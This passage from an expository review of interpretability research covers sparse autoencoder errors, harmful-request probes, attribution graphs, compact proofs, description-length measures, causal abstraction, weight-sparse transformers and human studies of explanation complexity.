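The predictable part of the error is consistent with the list being too short. A feature missing from the list still contributes to the activation, and a linear formula may be able to recover that contribution. This part shrank as the list grew. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size across lists of very different lengths, as long as the number of features active at once stayed the same. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the two parts separately, 59% of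 the unpredictable part's variance was unexplained, against 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. They infer that the unpredictable part contains fewer of the features missing from the list. The differences are small, so this is suggestive evidence at best.

Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the network's predictions roughly in proportion to the amount added. A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

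If some of the error is structure that a list of features cannot express, one candidate is the circular representations that earlier work found in language models. A network might, for example, arrange the months around a circle. A position on a circle takes two coordinates, whereas each feature in a sparse autoencoder is a single direction that can only be more or less active. An autoencoder can approximate the circle with many features, one for each short stretch, but a reader who sees them listed separately may miss that they form a circle. Engels and colleagues do not show that circles or any other specific shape cause the errors they measured.

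### What a simple probe found and the features lost

An autoencoder could have a large error and still capture everything people care about. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by comparing autoencoder features with a linear probe at detecting harmful requests to a chat-trained version of Gemma 2. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. Like the honesty direction, it simplifies the network without breaking it into parts, and it doesn't explain how the network uses the information the probe finds.

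They trained detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including some disguised with tricks that had not appeared in training. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capitals. The probe scored 0.999, where 1 means it always ranks a harmful request above a harmless one and 0.5 means guessing. A detector based on a single feature did much worse. A detector combining about twenty features fit the training examples but did noticeably worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoders further on chats closed only about half the gap.

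The team had expected a few meaningful features to carry over to new requests better than a probe with thousands of weights, which might rely on accidental details of the training examples. To see whether the autoencoder was discarding useful information, they also trained a probe on its reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by only 0.0018 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on new ones, about 27 times as much. As in the bracket networks, the loss barely showed on inputs like those used to build the detector.

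In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested sparse autoencoder features in conditions where they ought to help, including scarce data and mislabelled examples. The features sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve the results.

The features can still be useful despite these comparisons. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for, but an autoencoder can find something unexpected. In the DeepMind study, a feature for question marks showed that only the harmless training requests contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental clues from the data, which probably helped the probe do so well. However, Kantamneni and Engels also found such clues with simpler methods.

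Smith and colleagues also warn that their result has several possible causes. The autoencoder might have missed relevant features or learned them badly. Even with a perfect list of the network's features, a few of them might not be enough to capture harmful intent, because people's judgement of harm may not be a simple combination of the network's concepts. The team gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

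### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

A list of features does not show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps a network takes on a single prompt. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied the method to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a smaller model with eighteen layers.

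Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reproduces the outputs of a transformer's blocks of ordinary units using a few active features from a large list. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of the blocks in that layer and all later ones. The largest list had 30 million features for Haiku and 10 million for the smaller model. Replacing the blocks with the transcoder produces a replacement network that people can read more easily. For the smaller model, the replacement network's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded tokens that were very easy for the original to predict or that it got wrong.

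To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back everything the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns, meaning how much each head copies from each token, at their values in the original network. The outputs now match exactly, but only because of these corrections. In the graph, each correction becomes an error node. Error nodes influence later features, but no arrows lead into them, because the method does not explain where the errors come from. For arrows between features, the strength is

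strength = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the input of the later feature. Because the attention patterns are fixed, such contributions add up.

On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the smaller model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to a feature that promotes "DAG". A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the nodes with the least influence and group similar features by hand. For another acronym, they report how a completeness score changes as they remove nodes. The score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that does not come from errors or removed nodes, with more weight on the nodes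 that matter most to the output:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The graph has a long tail of nodes that add little, like the one in Chinchilla. Going from 27 to 55 nodes raises the completeness score by 0.12, but the last 99 nodes add only 0.04. The score also overstates how much of the whole process a reader can follow. If every step accounts for 80% of its input, two steps in a row account for only 64%. In one representative graph with a score of 0.80, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes.

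The graph can leave out much more when a prompt is unusual. When the team asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled capitals and misspellings, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

Other failures come from what the graph cannot represent. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that an attention head copied that word because it followed "Aunt". Since the method takes attention patterns as given, it cannot explain them. Similarly, when Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows a path from the letter B but not how the model chose that option. Lieberum and colleagues' study of Chinchilla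 had examined the kind of attention heads whose patterns these graphs leave unexplained. The graphs also show only active features, but inactive features can matter too. For example, Haiku may invent an answer because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs leave out attention, which in many cases makes them "essentially useless". They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. Anthropic later released the method for use on models with public weights, and its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says the graphs only partially reveal the steps a model takes.

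A graph with no error nodes could still show the wrong steps, because the transcoder may produce the right outputs through different steps from the original network. The researchers tested this by changing features and comparing the effects in their corrected replacement and the original network. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Their case studies mostly rely on coarser tests, such as whether suppressing a group of features pushes the output in the expected direction.

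The labels can be wrong too. When the team tested addition features on every sum of two numbers below 100, they found that several labels they had based only on example texts were wrong. One feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" actually detected the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Few topics allow such a complete check, so features for something like refusal probably have worse labels. Features are a better vocabulary than single units, but they still have the problem found with BERT's unit 221.

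### Immature tools or a limit in principle?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott cite this record as a reason to study patterns across whole networks instead. Many mechanistic researchers reply that the losses occur because the methods are still young. Engels and colleagues conclude that there is room to make autoencoders "better, not just bigger", and Ameisen and colleagues expect to improve both the features and how they handle attention.

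Their own results partly support this. An earlier design, which gave each layer its own transcoder, traced 37% of the influence back to the prompt in the representative graph. The cross-layer design traced 61% with the same total number of features. Changing the method therefore recovered much of what had looked inexplicable. The missing attention patterns are also clearly a fault of the tool, because researchers could already explain the "Aunt Sally" case in small networks with older methods.

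But when a network reinforces the same concept over several layers, the cross-layer design shows it as a single step. In one example, it collapsed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features into one layer. This makes the graph shorter and easier to read, but if the original network does go through those steps, the graph explains it less faithfully. A higher score for tracing influence doesn't show whether the tool has come closer to the network's own process.

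Longer lists of features have a similar drawback. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder can reproduce the network more accurately while making it harder to state any general rule. Researchers are trying to fix this with autoencoders that learn broad and narrow features together, and Smith and colleagues find the early results encouraging. They also think it is very hard to tell fixable flaws from fundamental ones, and are unsure whether networks contain a single true set of concepts to find.

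Researchers can test a method on networks whose features are already known to see whether its errors come from a flaw in the method or from something in the network that it cannot represent. They have done this with networks trained on board games, where the position of every piece is recorded. If the method misses features there, the method is at fault. If it recovers them all but still leaves a large error on a language model, the language model probably contains something the method cannot represent.

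It would also help to compare very different vocabularies while holding the size of the explanation fixed. The unpredictable error in Gemma 2 does not shrink as the list of features grows, but it does shrink when more features may be active at once. So far, this looks like a limit on explanations that use few features at a time, and only for one family of methods. If explanations of the same size using circles, hierarchies and other vocabularies all left about as much unexplained, a limit on short explanations would become more likely. If one of them removed most of the error, the problem would have been the old vocabulary. Suzuki and Wang's theorem can't decide this, because it rules out only short explanations that are completely exact. Even a tiny inaccuracy would be consistent with the theorem, and the errors here are far larger.

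Better tools can't eliminate small contributions that the network uses, but they might show that thousands of them follow one rule, which a reader could learn instead of a long list. Whether such a rule exists depends on the network. To test a proposed rule, researchers can write down its predictions before running the network on unfamiliar inputs, then check whether it predicts the combined effect of parts that nobody examined individually. Lower reconstruction error would be weaker evidence, since *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that it may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

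## How much accuracy does a shorter explanation cost?

Tests on sampled inputs can show that a simplified explanation loses accuracy, but not how much it loses over all inputs, because there are usually too many to test. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by studying networks small enough to check on every input. It turns explanations of these networks into proofs of a minimum accuracy, then compares each proven minimum with the network's actual accuracy.

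### Proving how often a small network is right

Each network reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It is a transformer with one attention head and no MLP layers. The team trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and on average they got 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs right.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its share of the attention by about 3.4. Given 12, 40, 7 and 38, the head therefore attends about twelve times as much to 40 as to 38 and almost ignores the other two. The output depends very little on the order of the numbers or on a direct path through which the last number can affect it without passing through the head.

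To get a guarantee from this, the team wrote programs that calculate a number from a network's weights, and proved that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. A complete proof includes every step of the calculation, so they used the number of arithmetic operations to estimate the proof's length. Wherever an explanation leaves something unspecified, they had to assume the worst case.

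| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and uses no understanding of it.

The cubic proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average of what it copies. For the input 5, 23, 41, 17, it checks simpler inputs that keep the largest number, 41, and the last number, 17, and use at most one other number from the original, such as 5, 5, 41, 17 and 23, 23, 41, 17. If the network gets all of these right, it must get the original right. There are only about 64³ combinations of a largest, a last and one other number, hence the name "cubic". If the network fails on any of the simpler inputs, the proof counts the original as a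 failure too, even if the network gets it right. Such false alarms account for the drop from 0.9992 to 0.9531.

The sub-cubic proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers. Small numbers get little attention whatever the last number is, so the proof groups them and assumes the worst case for the group, which causes many more false alarms. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is only 16 times shorter than the cubic proof and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

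The number of unexplained dimensions measures how much understanding a proof uses. It is the number of values that someone who accepts the explanation's structure would still have to look up to know everything about the network's behaviour. If the network is treated as a black box, they would have to look up 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values. Someone who knows that the network consists of an attention step, a copying step and a direct path needs only three tables of 64 by 64 values and two small ones for position, or about 2¹⁴ values. Across the team's 102 types of proof, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained.

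### Better explanations of the same length

The two sub-cubic proofs in the table are about equally long, but one guarantees twice as much accuracy because it uses an extra fact about the network. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of f + g, where y and z can each be 0 or 1:

f = 10y  g = −10y + z

The sum is always z, so its smallest value is 0. If checking every combination takes too much computation, the proof can instead add the smallest values of f and g, which are 0 and −10. The result, −10, is far too low because f is smallest when y is 0 and g is smallest when y is 1. But someone who knows that g depends mostly on y can take the average of g over z, which is −10y + ½, and move it into f. This leaves ½ and z − ½, whose smallest values add up to 0, the right answer.

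Among proofs of about 2²¹ operations, the guaranteed accuracy ranged from about 0.000003 to 0.702, so length alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a proof can guarantee.

The accuracy a proof can guarantee also depends on how closely its explanation matches the network. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace the full table of attention scores with its strongest pattern, that larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is typically about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varies across networks. When the ratio was higher, the replacement left out less of what the network does, and proofs of the same length tended to guarantee more accuracy. Even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio explained only about 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy.

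Compact proofs could therefore be used to choose between explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed conflicting mechanisms. If both teams turned their explanations into proofs of the same length, the explanation whose proof gave the higher guarantee would have a better claim to describe the network.

### How small errors add up

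A short proof gives a lower accuracy figure partly because it must guarantee that figure. "It outputs the largest number" is a very short explanation, and it correctly predicts 99.92% of the networks' answers. A sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of only about 70% because it has to allow for failures that never happen.

Many of these imaginary failures come from small errors. A network calculates its attention scores by multiplying several tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues approximated the product by its strongest pattern, the error was small. Approximating each table separately takes less computation, but then the proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

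To see why, suppose we add up 10,000 errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are unrelated, most of the errors cancel and the total is usually around 100 in either direction. But a proof with no information about the signs must allow for a total of 10,000. The team suspects that there is often no short, readable reason why errors inside a network cancel. They suggest estimating the typical case instead of proving a bound on the worst case, which is the idea behind heuristic explanations.

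This problem is likely to get worse in larger networks, where errors pass through more layers. The team repeated the proofs on 604 more networks, but these were of the same kind and differed in how many numbers they took as input. In 2025, *Evaluating Explanations* still listed informative guarantees for much larger networks as an open problem. The trade-offs in the table may therefore not hold for a language model.

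### Counting explanations and corrections in bits

A more general way to compare length and accuracy is to measure both in bits. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, start from a standard principle in statistics called minimum description length:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

The corrections are what someone would have to add to the explanation to recover exactly what the network does. Suppose a network answers yes or no to 1,000 questions. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits. A 50-bit rule gets all but ten of them right, and it takes about ten bits to point out each exception, so the total is 150 bits. Adding 60 bits to the rule to cover eight of the exceptions reduces the total to 130. Spending another 40 bits on the last two would bring it back up to 150, so by this measure the explanation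 should leave them out. (Surprise accounting, a method for judging explanations that machines read, adds up costs in a similar way.)

The sum treats all exceptions alike, although one of the last two might be the only question on which the network reveals a password. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a limit on the error and look for the least complex explanation that stays within it. The idea comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies problems such as how small an image file can be at a given quality. The 50-bit rule is enough if the limit is ten errors, but a limit of two requires a 110-bit explanation. The person who needs the explanation chooses the limit and how to measure the error, and can choose to count only errors on the inputs that matter to them. Such a limit is easier to set for a network than for a statistical model of noisy data, because the network's exact behaviour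 is available for comparison, while the true pattern behind the data is unknown.

They apply the limit to every part of the network that the explanation describes:

difference(part, part as rebuilt from the explanation) ≤ limit

This rules out descriptions like "a mathematical function", which are true of every part but too vague to rebuild any of them. It also requires both explanatory and behavioural faithfulness. They argue that an explanation that gets every part right must get the whole network right. That is correct if the limit is zero, but with a higher limit, small errors in the parts can add up to a large error in the whole, as the proofs about attention scores showed.

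A shorter description does not always cost accuracy. In a small example from the same paper, a classifier reads 64 numbers and scores a picture for two animals and two colours. Each weight costs 8 bits, and each part or connection costs 16 bits:

| Description of the classifier | Parts and connections | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large table | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour calculations mixed | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
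| Animal and colour calculations separate | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

All three descriptions give the same outputs. The separate calculations take fewer bits because the colour scores don't depend on the information used for the animals. The number of bits assigned to each item is arbitrary, and the paper leaves automating the search for such descriptions to future work. But the example shows that researchers can sometimes shorten an explanation without losing accuracy by finding better places to divide the network.

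### Why complexity depends on the reader

The 1,744 bits do not include the effort of understanding what each part does. Gauderis and colleagues count this separately, as an interpretation cost:

complexity of the explanation ≤ representation cost + interpretation cost

The representation cost covers the parts and their connections and doesn't depend on the reader. The interpretation cost covers linking the parts to concepts the reader already has. If a part computes a Fourier transform, an engineer needs only the name, but someone who has never heard of it may need several pages of explanation. Separating the animal and colour calculations shortens the representation by 80 bits, so the explanation becomes simpler only if the separation adds no more than 80 bits of interpretation. The minimum length in Suzuki and Wang's theorem also depends on what the explanation supplies and what the reader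 already knows.

Nobody can measure the interpretation cost directly. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives short descriptions to structures people tend to find easy, such as hierarchies or networks with few connections. Shortening a description should then also make it easier to understand. This works only if people can understand most of the regularities that make a capable network succeed, which the paper treats as a conjecture. The paper also acknowledges that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing capacity, so they model human readers poorly.

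Even for a single reader, different measures of simplicity can give different results. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with two features from a list of 1,000, and another describes it with one feature from a list of a million. The second description uses fewer features, but both take about twenty bits, because picking an item takes about ten bits from a list of 1,000 and about twenty from a list of a million. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, measuring in bits gave researchers a principled way to decide how long the list should be. Counting active features had made longer lists look better than they were.

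### When any algorithm fits any network

The length of an explanation may matter more because accuracy tests don't reliably expose bad explanations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a strict test meant to prevent "just-so" stories unrelated to a network's internal workings. An algorithm passes if changing one of its intermediate values has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that almost any algorithm can pass if the correspondence can be arbitrarily complicated.

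One of their tasks uses sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores one intermediate value, whether the giver was named first or second, and uses it to output the other person's name. To test the algorithm, the researchers run the network on a sentence where the giver is named first. They take the activations that supposedly store this value and insert them into a run on a sentence where the giver is named second. If the algorithm is right, the network's answer in that second run should change from the first name to the second.

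Researchers find these activations with an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations so that the intermediate value is stored in just a few numbers. They usually allow only linear maps, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered, that the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that some setting of each layer's activations leads to each possible output. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can do the computation that the explanation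 attributes to the network. Because every input has its own activations, the map can in effect identify the input, calculate the intermediate value itself, and choose activations that make the network give the required answer.

The experiments also included networks that can't do the task, which the theorem does not cover. A map that was itself a neural network matched the algorithm to language models with random weights, with 100% accuracy in tests. For a model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

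The complicated maps did badly when the researchers trained them on one set of names and tested them on another, so testing on unfamiliar inputs can expose some false matches. Sutter and colleagues say they still have no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

One solution is to count the map as part of the explanation. The algorithm for the sentences about giving fits on one line, but the claim that a particular network uses it also depends on the map, and an eight-layer map takes many thousands of bits to write down. A more complicated map would then be worth using only if it saved more bits of correction than it added. The total still depends on how the map is encoded, so this method doesn't give a single right answer, but with it researchers can't hide an explanation's complexity in the map.

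### Training networks that are easier to explain

Developers can accept a network that is less capable or needs more compute instead of accepting a less accurate explanation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried this at OpenAI by training language models in which most weights were zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each unit was connected to just a few others.

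The models learned to predict Python code. The team tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well overall.

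The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. When the researchers fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation, the model could still do the task. When they fixed the circuit this way instead, performance collapsed.

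Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. The team predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. Correctly predicting a failure on a new kind of input is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size alone.

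However, each of these circuits explains only one task, not everything its parts do. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only nine. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short rule can describe when an individual weight matters in any text like the model's training data. They had a language model write a rule for each weight. A rule passed if using the weight only where the rule applied restored at least 75% of the performance lost by removing the weight everywhere, and using it only where the rule did not apply restored at most 25%.

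On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from the OpenAI model passed reliably, as did 9.6% of those from a sparse model trained on simple stories. In a dense version of the story model, 1.5% passed, and in another small dense language model, 0.4% did. Sparse training makes weights much easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed the test. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed.

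According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and is more capable, but the team found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, so they don't consider this a practical way to build the most capable systems.

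They also tried to explain a four-layer dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar change in a different task had a weaker effect. The translation from sparse to dense is linear, so the bridge is less able to perform the computation itself than the maps that Sutter and colleagues used. The evidence so far is limited to two such changes in one small dense model.

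## How much detail can a person use?

The quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues found has 12 nodes and 9 connections. This is tiny for a language model, but it is more than most people can keep in mind at once. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller argued that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for about seven items. Many later estimates are closer to four.

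However, a single item can contain a lot of information. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen et al., 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA. Nine separate letters are hard to remember, but someone who knows the American agencies only has to remember CIA, FBI and NSA. Psychologists call these groups chunks. A reader can similarly remember the circuit as three steps: detect the opening quotation mark, work out whether it is single or double, and copy the answer to the end of the text. How much detail a person can use therefore depends partly on what they already know.

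### Difficult material and difficult presentation

The educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s to explain why some lessons overwhelm students. The theory distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the material, from extraneous load, which comes from how someone presents it.

Intrinsic load depends mostly on how many things a learner has to consider together. A student can learn a list of fifty foreign words one at a time, but to learn the word order of an eight-word sentence, the student has to think about all eight words at once. Intrinsic load also depends on the learner, because a fluent speaker already treats each common pattern as a single chunk.

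A diagram with numbered parts and a key on another page creates extraneous load, because the reader has to remember each number while turning the page. Printing the names on the diagram removes this load without removing any information.

Explanations of networks can have both problems. A circuit diagram that identifies its features only by number and describes them in a separate file adds extraneous load, which a better layout would reduce without making the explanation less faithful. If an output depends on how six features interact, that load is intrinsic, and a better layout won't reduce it. Either the reader has to learn some of the interactions first, or the writer has to leave some out, which often makes the explanation less faithful.

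### New concepts cost more than extra lines

Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, after excluding those who failed the practice questions or took very long breaks. Participants read short lists of rules that a machine-learning system had supposedly learned about aliens, such as "if it is snowing or the alien is sleepy, it wants fruit or grains". In a second version, the rules matched symptoms to medicines. The researchers chose aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

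Participants had to predict what the system would recommend, judge whether a given recommendation was one the system would make, or judge whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The researchers also varied the rules, using lists of two to ten lines in which each rule ended in two or five options. Some lists contained up to five concepts, which were recurring combinations of conditions such as "snowing and sleepy". Half the time the researchers gave these concepts a name and a definition, and half the time they wrote them out in full in the rules.

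| Change to the rules | Extra seconds (food) | Extra seconds (medicine) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more option in each rule | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the same conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

These times come from people who answered correctly. The effects of concepts and of naming them were statistically significant in both versions, the effects of length in only one, and the effect of repetition in neither. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with time pressure.

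The researchers had expected names to help. Naming a concept makes each rule shorter, but the reader has to find the definition and connect it to the rule. This is some evidence about how much effort interpretation takes, which Gauderis and colleagues could not measure directly. In the experiment, each name appeared in the rules only twice, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning it. A name that a researcher uses every day, such as "attention head", is more likely to be worth learning.

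The design of the questions may also explain why concepts took readers more time than lines. Readers could skip lines that did not apply to their alien, but they had to use every concept, so the seconds per concept include extra steps of reasoning. If this accounts for much of the difference, a long explanation can be easy to use as long as each question requires only a small part of it and the reader can find that part.

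People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than questions about what the system would recommend, and they were wrong more often. This matters because people who check an AI system for safety often need to know what it would do in different circumstances.

### Seeing the formula and missing its mistakes

People can follow an explanation and still make worse decisions with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, nearly all with a model's help. The model was a formula that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded price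 for almost every apartment. Differences in people's behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. The test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the others who had a model, a large effect. But they did not follow the model's predictions any more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. On typical apartments, people would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

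The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price for this apartment was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not. The difference was only about 0.2 standard deviations, but a second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, found it again at about 0.3.

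In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they heard about the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, 800 people saw either the two-fact formula or only its predictions, and the difference returned, at about 0.35 standard deviations. But when the researchers added a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

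Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people missed what was odd about the apartment because the formula overloaded them with information. But they did not measure mental load, and a formula with two multipliers is unlikely to fill anyone's working memory. The formula may instead have distracted people. The warning does not settle this, because it pointed directly at the problem and would probably have helped whatever the cause. People who saw the eight-fact formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions, at following them and at estimating typical prices, which is better evidence for overload. However, the researchers had not predicted this pattern and found it only after the first two experiments.

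Lage and colleagues cite a study of medical decision aids in which very detailed explanations increased doctors' trust but also made them rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

Seeing inside a model can still be useful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came up with the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and noticing that it would overvalue bathrooms. They were looking for a weakness, while the people the formula hindered were pricing one apartment after another for a small fee.

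### Fuller explanations of a music recommender

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) compared two ways of simplifying an explanation. It can describe less of the system, which reduces completeness, or describe the system as simpler than it is, which reduces what they call soundness, a property close to explanatory faithfulness.

The study's system recommended songs by finding people with similar tastes among 200,000 listeners to choose artists, then using 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. A decision tree is a series of questions about a song, such as how loud or fast it is. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and received explanations on paper. The most accurate explanations showed four of the 100 trees, while the least accurate replaced all 100 with a single rule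 about one property of the song. The most complete explanations also included a flow chart of the whole process, and the least complete left out the chart and the system's confidence in each song.

The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements about the system from correct ones. People given the most accurate and most complete explanations got three of the top four scores, including the highest, 8.4. Most people given a moderate version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the moderate version to work best and the fullest explanations to overload people.

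People who received accurate but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores. The two groups with the most accurate explanations expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail roughly twice as often as the other groups, and they looked at the tree diagrams repeatedly.

People who received complete but oversimplified explanations had the second-highest average score and rated the benefits highest relative to the mental demand, effort and frustration. But this group included the three people who trusted their explanations least. One of them could not see why the explanation kept mentioning only loudness. The simplification saved effort, but it also made the explanation wrong in a way people could notice.

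These results are only suggestive, because each group had four or five people and there were no tests of statistical significance. Part of the advantage of completeness is also unsurprising, because only the people with the most complete explanations had seen the flow chart. A researcher also asked everyone about each song, so participants had to pay attention to explanations that ordinary users might ignore.

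These results seem to conflict with those on apartment prices, where the most detailed presentation did worst. But Kulesza and colleagues measured how well people had learned the system after a session of up to two hours, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured decisions about individual apartments. Detail may help people learn how a system works but make it harder for them to judge a single case.

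People can receive a complete explanation without realizing that it is complete. Every participant received a full list of the song properties that the system used, but each at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the system had access to the lyrics.

### What specialists want to know

Studies of experts might give different results, because experts have more chunks to work with. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) designed a display that shows several explanations of the same model side by side. One consists of rules taken from the model's decision trees, and the others score how far each input pushed the prediction towards or away from a given outcome. Three specialists found the display useful for identifying important inputs and for not trusting predictions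 too much. The specialist without a background in explainable AI had more trouble connecting the rules to the scores. Cognitive load theory would predict this, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one person.

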